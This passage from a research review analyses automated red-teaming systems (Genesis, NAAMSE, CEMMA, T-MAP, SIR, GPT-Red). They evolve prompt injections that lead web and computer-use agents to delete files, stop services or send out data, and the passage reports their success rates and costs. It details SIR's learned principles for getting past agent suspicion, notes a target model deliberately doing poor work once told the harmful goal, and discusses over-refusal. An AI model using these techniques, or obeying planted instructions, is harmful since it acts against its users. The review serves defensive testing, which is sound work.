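The second conclusion is that models with stronger safety alignment are often easier to fool with messages that look authoritative. Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Lu and colleagues argue that it also teaches the model to obey anything that looks like a system message.

The mechanism is plausible, but comparing five models can't establish it, because they differ in size, training data and developer as well as in alignment. The results also don't clearly fit the claim. Lu and colleagues single out GPT-4V for its extensive alignment training, but its average of 61.4% is near the bottom of EVA's range and below Qwen2.5-VL's 68.4%.

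Capability is a rival explanation. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested web agents on dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick users, such as preselected extras or false countdowns. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL trained on the same data, the dark patterns worked on the smallest model (3 billion parameters) in 38.5% of cases and on the largest (72 billion) in 73.7%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

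Larger models may be more gullible, but some of the increase with size may come only from their getting far enough in a task to be tricked. The smallest Qwen model completed the user's task in only 11.7% of cases, and in about half of its cases it neither fell for the dark pattern nor reached the user's goal. When such cases are excluded, the dark pattern worked on the smallest model at least 77% of the time and on the largest somewhere between 74% and 100% of the time.

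Studies across many models don't find that more capable agents are consistently more vulnerable. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents. The correlation between attack success and MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. With only 19 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.20, so there may be no relationship.

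*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability. So Lu and colleagues may be right that alignment training affects vulnerability. But teaching a model to follow its user is different from teaching it to follow any official-sounding text, and some kinds of training evidently reduce vulnerability.

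*LaSM* gives alignment the opposite role, crediting it with making a model evaluate a pop-up's content instead of being misled directly. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to attack the same base model before and after alignment training, vary only how authoritative the pop-up sounds, and exclude cases in which the model lacked the skill to click the right button.

The published abstract doesn't mention a paradox. There, Lu and colleagues write instead of a "fundamental alignment flaw in current multimodal representations".

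### Checking what a pop-up is for

Lu and colleagues propose "semantic intent verification" as a direction for defences, which means checking what a message is meant to make the agent do as well as how it looks. A warning could look official and still fail the check if its request did not serve the user's task.

Cuvin and colleagues tested a similar check. A second model, the guardrail, looked at each page and pointed out any dark patterns, and the agent had instructions to avoid them. This reduced the effectiveness of dark patterns by 28.6% on average, compared with 12% when the agent got only definitions and examples. The guardrail worked especially well against false urgency, cutting its effectiveness by more than four-fifths. It did worse than definitions and examples against misdirection, which includes misleading wording. On this evidence, a check might stop EVA's urgent pop-ups more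 easily than those that imitate a trusted source. Some agents still followed the dark pattern after a correct warning.

Nguyen and colleagues tested defences on a set of cases where attacks often succeeded. Filters designed for chatbot safety lowered the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%. Stricter instructions in the agent's own prompt lowered it to 14.3%, but reduced some models' ability to do their normal work. The filters had been built to recognise harmful conversations, whereas the guardrail in *DECEPTICON* checked specifically for deception in an interface.

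*LaSM* instead scales the computations in selected layers of the model. This made Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B more robust to pop-ups, but it requires access to the model's weights, so users of closed models would need an external check.

Any of these defences would also need testing against an attacker who searches again, as AgentVigil did. For EVA, that would mean repeating the discovery phase on the defended agent to build a new rule library.

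## Genesis, NAAMSE and CEMMA: evolving populations of attacks

Genetic search works on many candidate attacks at once, whereas EVA rewrites a single text. Each round takes more runs, but the search can follow several ideas and combine them.

### How genetic search works on text

A genetic search starts with a population of candidates, tests each one and gives it a fitness score. Selection picks the highest-scoring candidates as parents. Crossover combines two parents into a new candidate, and mutation changes a single parent. The offspring form the next generation.

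Random changes to a text usually produce nonsense, so a language model now rewrites and combines the texts. *DEI* (2026), a study of evolutionary search with several language models, traces this idea to a 2022 system that used a model trained on code to mutate programs.

In the invented example below, the harmless goal is to get a web page summariser to mention teapots. A judge scores each summary from 0 to 10 for how prominently it mentions them.

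| Generation | Text placed on the page | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A sentence about teapots | Seed | 2 |
| 1 | A list of five teapots | Seed | 5 |
| 1 | A rhyme about a teapot | Seed | 6 |
| 1 | The word "teapot" three times | Seed | 1 |
| 2 | A rhyme about a teapot | Kept from generation 1 | 6 |
| 2 | A rhyme that names five teapots | Crossover of the list and the rhyme | 8 |
| 2 | A rhyme about a blue teapot | Mutation of the rhyme | 4 |
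| 2 | A list of ten teapots | Mutation of the list | 5 |

Raising the average score from 3.5 to 5.75 took only seven runs, because the search didn't need to retest the rhyme it kept. Crossover produced the best text, which small changes to either parent would probably not have led to. But the population is also less varied, since every text is now a list or a rhyme.

A search with N candidates per generation, G generations and r runs per candidate takes about N × G × r runs. Setting r to 1 saves money, but a candidate that succeeds by luck can then become a parent.

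### Genesis: evolving strategies for web agents

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) attacks web agents through hidden text in a page's HTML and uses the same measure of success as AdvAgent.

Genesis evolves strategies, which are general descriptions of how to attack, and uses them to write a new text for each page. It stores each strategy either in plain language or as a short program that builds the text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) also searches over strategies, and notes that doing so makes attacks easier for people to interpret but leaves a smaller space to search.

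For each task, Genesis retrieves the ten stored strategies from the most similar earlier tasks. A language model mutates those that scored below 5 and combines those that scored above 5. It then writes an attack based on the old and new strategies. If the agent's action exactly matches the attacker's goal, the attack scores 10. Otherwise, a language model reads the agent's response and scores the attack from 1 to 9 by how close it came. Another model call summarises the attempt as a strategy, which Genesis stores with its score. Genesis has no fixed population size or number of generations, since its library of strategies grows throughout.

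The researchers used 240 tasks to build the library and 600 to test it, with ten attempts per test task. These are the success rates against the web agent SeeAct:

| Model behind the agent | AdvAgent | Genesis, starting with an empty library | Genesis, starting with a trained library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 19.3% | 24.0% |

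Starting with an empty library, Genesis does about as well as AdvAgent. The differences are at most 1.1 points, and the standard error of a difference is two to three points. Learning from the training tasks first adds five to nine points. Genesis also keeps learning during the test, so earlier test tasks improve its results on later ones. In each row, the same model ran the agent and wrote the attacks, so the low rates for GPT-5 may be partly due to the change of attacker.

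A library built with one model often helped against another. Libraries from Gemini and GPT-5 raised success against GPT-4o to about 55%, slightly more than GPT-4o's own library did. Against GPT-5, libraries from Gemini and GPT-4o reached only 21% to 22%, too close to the empty library's 19.3% to show a benefit.

### What the genetic operators added

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of Genesis to measure what each contributes:

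| Version of Genesis | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.0% | 44.9% |
| No mutation | 49.0% | 41.9% |
| No crossover | 41.3% | 35.2% |
| No scores, so neither mutation nor crossover | 35.1% | 29.8% |
| No scores, but with the agent's full responses stored | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| No library | 29.9% | 23.9% |

Crossover seems to matter much more than mutation, but the version that stores the agent's responses uses neither and still comes within 2.4 points of the complete system on both models. A language model that can read how the agent reacted to earlier attacks apparently gains little from explicit genetic operators. The library contributes far more than these operators, adding 21 to 23 points.

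The paper doesn't give the total number of queries. Testing alone allowed up to 6,000 agent steps per target, with ten attempts on each of 600 tasks. If training also allowed ten attempts per task, it took up to 2,400 more, the same as for AdvAgent.

### NAAMSE: exploring or refining

NAAMSE, which Pai and colleagues released in February 2026, sends its attacks directly to the target as user messages. It starts from a collection of more than 128,000 adversarial prompts, grouped by meaning. A language model judges how far the target complied and how harmful the response was, and the two ratings give a score from 0 to 100:

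s = A + H × (1 + p/10)

A runs from 25 for a full refusal to 75 for full compliance, and H from −20 for a harmless response to 30 for a harmful one. The value p is 1 if the response reveals personal data and 0 otherwise. A safe refusal scores 25 − 20 = 5. Full compliance with a harmful request gives 75 + 30 = 105, which NAAMSE caps at 100.

The score determines the next step:

| Score | Next step |
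|---|---|
| Below 50 | Explore a different part of the collection |
| 50 to below 80 | Refine, by trying prompts with a similar meaning |
| 80 to below 100 | Mutate the prompt more aggressively |
| 100 | Explore, because this weakness is already confirmed |

These thresholds are simpler than AgentVigil's selection rule because they use only the latest score. NAAMSE is only loosely a genetic search, since it describes many kinds of mutation but no crossover.

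The ablation compares the full system with versions that can only explore and refine, or only mutate. Each number is the average score of ten prompts from a single run, so the population is effectively one prompt and each run makes ten queries.

| Target and judge | Complete | Explore and refine | Mutate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by itself | 79.8 | 42.9 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged by Qwen3.5-122B | 61.8 | 40.2 | 19.8 |
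| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.6 | 13.9 | 3.5 |

The complete system ranks first each time, but this is weak evidence because each cell reports only one run. In the first row, its run also departs from the stated rule twice, by refining after scores of 37.7 and 100. Against Qwen, the complete system never scored above 36.3, so it found no serious failure. Pai and colleagues also ran larger searches on other models, with ten iterations of eight mutations each.

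### Why refusing everything is not safe

An agent that refuses every request would pass any test that counts only successful attacks. NAAMSE therefore also sends legitimate requests, drawn from a set of 50,000. High scores are bad in both tests, so the scoring is reversed for legitimate requests, with a needless refusal scoring about 80 and a helpful answer about 0.

Pai and colleagues checked this with two artificial agents. The one that always refuses scored 4.5 on attacks and 79.9 on legitimate requests. The one that always tries to comply scored 69.1 and 7.7. A tester should report both scores, because these agents fail in opposite ways but have similar averages, 42 and 38.

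For an agent that acts, the equivalent check is whether it still completes the user's task while under attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) introduces RETA, a defence that trains the agent to check planted instructions against the user's task. On AgentDojo with the small model Qwen3-4B, RETA and a filter called PIGuard look equally good by attack success rate alone, since both cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 33% to about 3%. But under those attacks, the agent completed the user's task 59% of the time with RETA and only 34% with PIGuard.

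### CEMMA: evolving the text and retraining the defender

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEMMA, which attacks multimodal chat models. The attacker is a user who sends an image and text to get a forbidden answer. CEMMA keeps each image fixed and evolves only the text, because editing the image would enlarge the search space and could change what the request means.

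Besides mutation, CEMMA uses two operators that carry a successful structure into other texts. Crossover takes the framing of a successful text and applies it to a failed one, keeping the failed text's request. Differential evolution adapts a method for optimising numbers, in which

x_new = x_c + F(x_a − x_b)

Here x_a, x_b and x_c are existing candidates and F sets the size of the change. In CEMMA's version for text, a language model identifies how a successful text differs from a failed one of the same kind, then makes a similar change to a third text.

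To test the attacker alone, the researchers evolved 60 candidates for five generations against the fixed model Qwen-VL-Plus, which takes about 300 queries. With GPT-5 as the generator, success on the SafeBench benchmark rose from 38.6% to a peak of 78.6%. With four other generators, the peak ranged from 62.7% to 75.9%. In a ten-generation ablation, mutation alone soon stopped improving, and all three operators together did best. The weaker kinds of attack improved very little when each kind evolved separately, so most of their improvement came from borrowing across kinds.

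Selection may account for part of the rise in success rate. A mutated text keeps its parent's request, so requests that the model readily answers can come to make up most of the population. Suppose attacks work 90% of the time on easy requests and 10% of the time on hard ones. If the share of easy requests grows from half to 80%, the success rate rises from 50% to 74% even if no text becomes more effective.

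In the full system, CEMMA adds each generation's successful attacks to an archive and retrains the defender to refuse them, mixing in many harmless conversations. This is a small-scale version of the joint training that GPT-Red carries out with far more compute. It used 20 candidates and three generations, or about 60 attack queries. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on test sets kept separate from training:

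| Defender | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.9% | 2.5% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 7.7% | 0% |
| CEMMA | 2.5% | 0% |
| Original model with a defensive prompt | 2.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained on fixed attacks, with the prompt | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| CEMMA with the prompt | 1.3% | 7.5% |

CEMMA and the defensive prompt block attacks equally well, but the prompt makes the original model refuse a fifth of harmless requests. The test sets were probably small, since the percentages are consistent with about 80 attacks. At that size, the improvement from 7.7% to 2.5% is a drop from six successful attacks to two. Shi and colleagues tested the retrained models only on fixed benchmarks. Running the evolutionary attacker again would be a harder test, as AgentVigil's second search showed.

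A tester of GUI agents could borrow the idea of keeping the appearance fixed and moving successful framings between kinds of attack. The costs don't carry over, since 300 queries at a cent each cost about $3, while 300 rollouts at $2 each cost $600. The success rate doesn't carry over either, because CEMMA's judge checks answers, not actions. The training goal would also have to change, because a model should refuse a harmful user, but an agent that finds a planted instruction should ignore it and finish its user's task.

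### Diversity against query savings

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that EVA's query-saving design limits the diversity of the attacks it can find. *T-MAP* (2026) tests how much sharing between candidates helps. Its targets are agents with real tools, such as email and file access, and its attacks are harmful requests from the user.

*T-MAP* keeps an archive with 64 cells, one for each combination of eight kinds of harm and eight styles of attack. Each cell holds the best prompt found so far for its combination, so a strong attack in one cell can't replace the prompts in other cells. The paper compares four methods, each with 300 prompts in each of five tool environments. The success rates given below are averages over three runs, and the counts of different tool sequences come from the main run.

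| Method | Cells with a completed attack | Different successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Write a new prompt each time | 10.5% | 6.0 |
| Refine each cell's own prompt | 14.6% | 9.2 |
| Adapt a successful prompt from another cell | 22.4% | 12.8 |
| *T-MAP* | 54.8% | 21.8 |

Adapting prompts from other cells beat refining each prompt alone, though its results varied widely between runs. It also produced the most similarly worded prompts of the four methods, so keeping a population doesn't guarantee diverse texts. *T-MAP* gains much more by also analysing why attacks succeeded or failed and recording which sequences of tool calls worked. The Genesis ablation is consistent with this, since stored responses compensated for most of the genetic operators' effect.

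The comparison favours sharing because the comparison rewards filling many cells, and 300 prompts allow fewer than five per cell. If most of the texts a model writes would succeed, a tester who needs only one working attack may prefer EVA's method. But if only one kind of attack in ten works on a target, a search that keeps rewriting the wrong kind may never succeed, so a varied population is worth the extra runs.

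Testing one environment in *T-MAP* cost between $3.85 and $13.67, including both the attacker's model and the target, GPT-5-mini. Cost can still limit testing. *RETA* ran its adaptive attacks, including a genetic search, on only 40 of 420 AgentDojo cases because each case needed its own search.

### When the judge guides the search

A judge's mistakes do more damage in a genetic search than in a final count, because a failed attack that the judge counts as a success can become a parent. Suppose 5% of the attacks in a population succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also counts 10% of the failures as successes. Then only 32% of the attacks it counts as successes are real ones. If the offspring inherit whatever misled the judge, the reported success rate can climb while the attacks get no better.

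*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found signs of this in attacks on chatbots. Of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, people rated only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. Best-of-N, which samples many responses and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful, ranked as the strongest attack in one comparison but the weakest after correction for false successes. Human ratings of harm also did not clearly rise as attacks were optimised further. The sample contains only responses that the first judge had flagged, so the other judges would probably do better on ordinary responses.

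NAAMSE is exposed to this problem because its main experiment uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, the judge and the model that writes the mutations. With Qwen as the judge, the average score for mutation alone fell from 54.8 to 19.8 on the same target. The mutated texts and responses may have differed between runs, so the judge may not explain the whole drop. Three other language models agreed that the prompts with the maximum score had succeeded, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's robustness depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions.

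CEMMA uses the same judge to select parents and to count successes. The judge does check whether each response addresses the original request, which guards against texts that drift towards an easier request. *T-MAP* compared its own judge with human raters on 96 cases and found a correlation of 0.83. T-MAP's judge was stricter than the raters, scoring 30% of the attacks they considered complete as only partial.

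Genesis is better protected against a biased judge, because its language model can award at most 9 points and only an exact match with the attacker's action counts as a success. Bias could still misdirect the search, but it couldn't inflate the reported success rate. Where no program can check the outcome, people can review the final attacks, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) did for every attack it reported.

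## SIR: learning reusable principles from failed attacks

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts red-teaming systems by what they keep after an attack. Some keep prompts or a trained attacker, some keep an archive of attacks, and others keep strategies. What a system keeps determines whether feedback from one task can help with another. MUZZLE carries nothing over between objectives, while EVA keeps rules drawn from its successes. SIR (self-improving red-teaming) keeps general principles drawn from its failures. Xiong and colleagues released it in August 2026 and tested it on complete runs of computer-use agents.

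SIR learns from failed attacks, which are plentiful when the target is robust. If only four of 50 attacks work, it still has 46 failures to learn from, whereas AdvAgent has nothing to imitate if no attack succeeds. But a failed attack shows only what didn't work, and SIR relies on a language model to guess what would have worked.

### Two loops

Each case combines a user's task, an attacker's goal and a starting environment. SIR looks for a text z that solves

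maximise over z: P(the agent achieves the attacker's goal and completes the user's task | z)

The attacker can write one forum comment, which the agent will read during its task, and can change nothing else. The method is black-box.

In the inner loop, a language model, Grok 4.3, writes the attack. It first drafts a text for the user's task and the attacker's goal. It then picks a few principles from a list of 11 that the researchers wrote in advance, and rewrites the draft to apply them together. Seven of the principles concern what the text claims, and four concern its style and placement. In a last rewrite, the model removes suspicious wording and draws on any principles SIR has learned so far. The target agent then runs the user's task once with the resulting comment in place.

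In the outer loop, the same model reads a summary of the failed run, about 650 tokens long. The summary includes the agent's first response to the planted text, which often explains why the agent refused. The model identifies the likely reason, such as distrust of the source, and writes a principle for getting around it. SIR adds the principle to a library that all cases share, removes duplicates and keeps the top five.

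Suppose the agent ignores the comment in the first case because a stranger wrote it. SIR writes a principle about earning trust and can apply it immediately to the second case, even if the attacker has a different goal. It tries the first case again in the next round. SIR stops working on a case when an attack succeeds or after ten attempts.

SIR's model ranks new principles by their predicted effectiveness, but the procedure does not measure how often each one succeeds. Xiong and colleagues describe the reasons behind the principles as hypotheses that they did not test separately. A principle can work even if its stated reason is wrong, but a poor principle can also take up one of the five places.

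### Results on 50 cases

Xiong and colleagues randomly drew 50 forum cases from RedTeamCUA. In each, the agent reads a forum thread and then does something on its own machine, such as installing software. The attacker's goals include deleting a file, stopping a service and sending data to a stranger. Programs check the state of the machine after each run, so no language model decides whether an attack worked. An attack counts as successful only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal and completes the user's task in the same run.

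| Target agent | Fixed template | SIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% (8.3–28.5%) | 54% (40.4–67.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% (1.1–13.5%) | 24% (14.3–37.4%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% (0–7.1%) | 28% (17.5–41.7%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and they are too wide to show whether Opus 4.8 or Gemini is harder to attack. SIR's advantage over the template is clearer because both methods faced the same cases. Of the 12 Opus 4.8 cases that only one method broke, SIR broke 11. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 0.6% of the time. This calculation treats the cases as independent, although SIR's shared library links them.

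The template also had only one attempt per case, while SIR had up to ten. On Opus 4.6 this explains little of the gap, because SIR's successful cases took an average of 1.2 attempts. At that average, at least 21 of the 27 successes came on the first attempt, so SIR's first attempts broke at least 42% of the cases, compared with the template's 16%.

Requiring the agent to finish the user's task made little difference to SIR's success rates, which would have been 60%, 24% and 32% without that requirement. In 53 of the 58 runs where the agent achieved the attacker's goal, it also completed the user's task. A user therefore can't conclude from a finished task that nothing went wrong, although the checks don't record whether the agent gave a warning.

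Among the larger groups of cases, sending data out was the hardest goal. It worked in 20% of cases on Opus 4.6 and 10% on the other two agents, while deleting a file worked in 50%, 36% and 29%. *RedTeamCUA* attributes its own low rates for data theft to the number of steps involved. An earlier version of the SIR paper suggests that sending data out is hard to pass off as routine maintenance. The machine's final state can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't show whether the agent tried and failed or never tried.

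### Fixed templates on newer agents

The template always uses the same urgent, commanding style. Its success rate was 16% on Opus 4.6 and zero on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a developer who tested Gemini only with this template would have found no weakness. Xiong and colleagues think that newer agents recognise the style and immediately reject the text.

Results from *RedTeamCUA* support this explanation, but they also show that the template did not lose effectiveness steadily. Its researchers ran several agents from start to finish on 50 cases, chosen because attacks on them had often worked before:

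| Target agent | Attacks that succeeded | Runs in which the agent identified the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 | 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not reach the planted text in 15 runs, and in seven others it failed to finish the attacker's task. Later models made fewer such mistakes, so attacks on them succeeded more often. Every failed attack on Opus 4.6 failed because the agent identified the injection. The 50% attack success rate against Opus 4.6 here is far above the 16% in the SIR study, probably because these were high-risk cases and the agent did not also have to complete the user's task.

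Anthropic has since released Opus 5, which the SIR study does not cover. Anthropic reports in the July 2026 system card that, in its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8 at resisting prompt injection, including during computer use. According to The Decoder, the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. SIR's rates are therefore probably too high for current agents, but a low rate against one attacker is weak evidence of safety against another, as Gemini's 0% under the template shows.

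### What the learned principles add

To isolate the effect of feedback, Xiong and colleagues compared SIR with a version that used only the 11 original principles. They also tested the learned principles on tasks that SIR had not used for learning, with one attempt per task.

| Target agent | 50 original cases, original principles | 50 original cases, learned principles added | Held-out tasks, original principles | Held-out tasks, learned principles added |
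|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 24% | 12% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 28% | 6% | 26% |

On the original cases, feedback added 27 successes across the three agents, out of 150 possible. According to the current paper, SIR had up to ten attempts per case both with and without feedback. An earlier version of the paper reports the same rates but describes the results without feedback as coming from a single round. If that description is right, some of the gain comes from extra attempts and not from what SIR learned.

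The held-out results fit the earlier description better. With one attempt per held-out task, the original principles did almost as well as they supposedly did with ten attempts on the original cases. Repeated attempts usually help much more than that, as they did in the GUI tests of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat described.

The held-out tasks are the fairer comparison because both versions had one attempt. The percentages are consistent with 50 tasks, in which case the eight-point gain on Opus 4.8 is only four tasks and could easily be chance. The 20-point gains on the other two agents are less likely to be chance.

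These tasks may still closely resemble the original cases. RedTeamCUA builds its 864 cases from nine user tasks and 24 attacker goals, so a new case can reuse a familiar user task. According to the earlier version of the SIR paper, the test machine also runs outdated software, which makes one project's installation fail predictably. One learned principle is to gain the agent's trust by predicting such failures, and all three of the paper's worked examples involve that project. The principle might be less useful on a machine where the installation works. A stricter test would hold out whole user tasks and update the software.

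### Transfer to other models

Xiong and colleagues also took two principles that SIR had learned on Opus 4.6 and added each to the original list, without further learning. One is the principle about predicted failures, and the other replaces direct commands with conditional advice. They then attacked the other two agents on the same 50 cases:

| Target agent | Original principles | With predicted failures | With conditional advice |
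|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% | 18% | 12% |

All four changes are improvements, but each amounts to two to five extra cases. Xiong and colleagues call the results exploratory. They suggest that a principle can help against a model from another developer, while SIR did better when it learned from each agent directly.

Strategies learned by one attacker can also help another. *Agent Against Agent* tested this by giving PIMiner's learned strategies to PAIR, which normally starts each case from scratch. A routing step chose the three most relevant strategies for each case, and PAIR had up to ten attempts against GPT-4o-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash writing the attacks, the success rate rose from 14% to 52%, and the strategies also helped five other attacker models. A tester could therefore pay for a strong model to discover strategies, then use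 them with a cheaper one. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so the gains might be smaller against a current agent.

### What the search costs

Xiong and colleagues give approximate prices for each part of SIR, which most of the earlier papers do not. The last three rows of this table are calculations from those prices:

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 50 attacks | $1 | $1 | $1 |
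| Running the agent on 50 cases | $150 | $250 | $25 |
| Analysing the failures, per round | At most $10 | At most $10 | At most $10 |
| Ten full rounds | At most $1,610 | At most $2,610 | At most $360 |
| Successful cases | 27 | 12 | 14 |
| Cost per success | At most $60 | At most $218 | At most $26 |

Running the agent accounts for at least 96% of the cost for Opus 4.8. One run costs $5, as much as writing 250 attacks or analysing 25 failures, so extra writing or analysis is worth paying for if it saves even a few runs. This is less true for Gemini, where a run costs $0.50 and an analysis up to $0.20.

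The upper bounds assume that all 50 cases stay in the search for ten rounds, but SIR drops a case once an attack succeeds. Successful cases took 1.2 attempts on average on Opus 4.6, 3.2 on Opus 4.8 and 2.7 on Gemini. If the unsuccessful cases used all ten attempts, each success cost about $31 on Opus 4.6, $182 on Opus 4.8 and $20 on Gemini.

Stopping early would have saved more money. Xiong and colleagues' project page shows the success rate on Gemini rising from 8% without feedback to 14%, 20% and then 28%, the final rate, over three rounds of feedback. If the run without feedback counts as the first attempt, reaching 28% took 179 runs and cost about $8.50 per success. But a tester can't know in advance that later rounds will add no successes. The earlier version of the paper describes a rule for stopping once two rounds in a row each add no more than five points, which would have cost about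 $12 per success here.

### When a library pays off

The number of runs per success, counting runs on cases that no attack broke, is the k in the cost formula. This table derives it from the reported rates, again assuming that SIR and MUZZLE used all ten attempts on every unbroken case:

| Runs of the agent per success | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template, one attempt | 6.3 | 25 | No successes |
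| Adapted MUZZLE, up to ten attempts | 64 | 121 | 161 |
| SIR, up to ten attempts | 9.7 | 35 | 28 |
| Original principles, one attempt on held-out tasks | 3.6 | 8.3 | 17 |
| Learned principles added, one attempt on held-out tasks | 2.1 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

On the two Claude models, the template needed fewer runs per success than SIR's full search, which spent most of its runs on cases it never broke. But the template found only eight successes on one model and two on the other, while SIR found 27 and 12. Repeating the same template text might not have found many more. A tester can start with a template to find a few examples of failure, but needs to search each case persistently to learn how many are vulnerable.

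Reusing the finished library is much cheaper. On the held-out tasks, a success on Opus 4.8 cost about $25 with the learned principles and $42 without them. If discovery cost about $2,180, the library would pay for itself after about 130 further successes on Opus 4.8, 190 on Opus 4.6, or 43 on Gemini. These estimates leave out the value of the successes found during discovery, and the Opus 4.8 estimate depends on a gain that may be due to chance.

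A library also has to recoup its cost before it goes out of date. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 three months after Opus 4.6, and SIR succeeded less than half as often on the newer model, even after it learned from that model's refusals.

### How fair the comparison with MUZZLE is

MUZZLE needed far more runs per success than SIR, but Xiong and colleagues tested their own adaptation of MUZZLE. They had both systems write their attacks in the same forum comment, which disabled MUZZLE's search for a vulnerable place on the site. The comparison therefore covers only how well each system improves the text of an attack in a fixed location.

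The adaptation also screens texts differently. It sends the model a short description of the situation with the user's task and the comment, rather than a saved request from a real run, so the model gets less information than the agent would. A text that does well in this screening may work poorly in the real run.

Both systems had up to ten runs per case, but the researchers did not match the number of other model calls. MUZZLE made up to ten screening calls before each run, as well as calls to its attacker and judge. SIR made four calls to write an attack and two to analyse a failure. The extra calls gave MUZZLE more chances to improve its text, so the mismatch probably did not favour SIR. But only SIR shared lessons across cases, and the systems also used different prompts and search procedures. SIR worked better as a whole in this setting, but the comparison does not show how much of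 the difference came from its principles.

### What the attacker can see

SIR is black-box, but it gets much more information than most real attackers would. It is given the user's exact task before writing the comment. After each run, it also gets a record of the agent's screens, actions and visible reasoning, along with whether the attack worked. Someone who leaves a comment on a public forum normally sees none of this, but they could run their own copy of a commercial agent on tasks they expect users to give it, then reuse what they learned. The held-out results, with one attempt per task, are closer to that situation than the 54% from the main test, although SIR was still given each user's task.

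A developer testing its own agent has all this information, so using it is reasonable. SIR needs only a summary of the agent's reasoning, and its diagnosis still helped on Gemini, which exposes only a summary.

A developer might also get better diagnoses from the target itself. SIR uses the same outside model to explain why an attack failed and to write the next one. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) separates these jobs. It finds that the session in which the attack failed explains the failure well but is much worse at writing a new attack, because the target refuses or deliberately does poor work once it is told the harmful goal. With the target's session diagnosing and a separate model writing, attacks succeeded 63.2% of the time on a benchmark covering telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding tasks, far more often than the baselines.

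SIR could adopt this division by continuing the failed session for one more reply. That reply would process the session's whole history, but it would cost much less than another run of up to 50 steps. If it produced a better diagnosis, it could avoid several more runs, which cost $5 each on an agent like Opus 4.8.

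## GPT-Red: training an attacker at the scale of a frontier model

SIR uses an ordinary language model to write its attacks. OpenAI instead trained a model specifically to attack other models. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI puts into the reinforcement learning of a commercial model. OpenAI evaluated the attacker by comparing it with people on scenarios from a public competition.

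### What people achieved

Gray Swan ran the competition for three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the results. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool-calling agents, 15 coding agents and eight computer-use agents.

In each scenario, participants saw a conversation between a user and an agent and could fill one slot in outside content, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. They knew exactly which action they had to get the agent to take. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could use several tools. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to give the user no sign of the attack. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the message.

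People made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or once in 31 attempts. The average hides large differences between models:

| Target | Attack success rate per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 12 |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 200 |

Participants eventually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

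The requirement to stay hidden lowers these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the remaining conditions in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Opus 4.5's final message met those conditions in only 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies that it took the action in about 2% of attempts. The 16% and 2% rates are more relevant to a tester who worries mainly about the action.

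Attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). But the rate against Gemini in computer use was 16.2%, and Opus 4.5 was also more vulnerable there (1.1%) than with other tools (0.6%).

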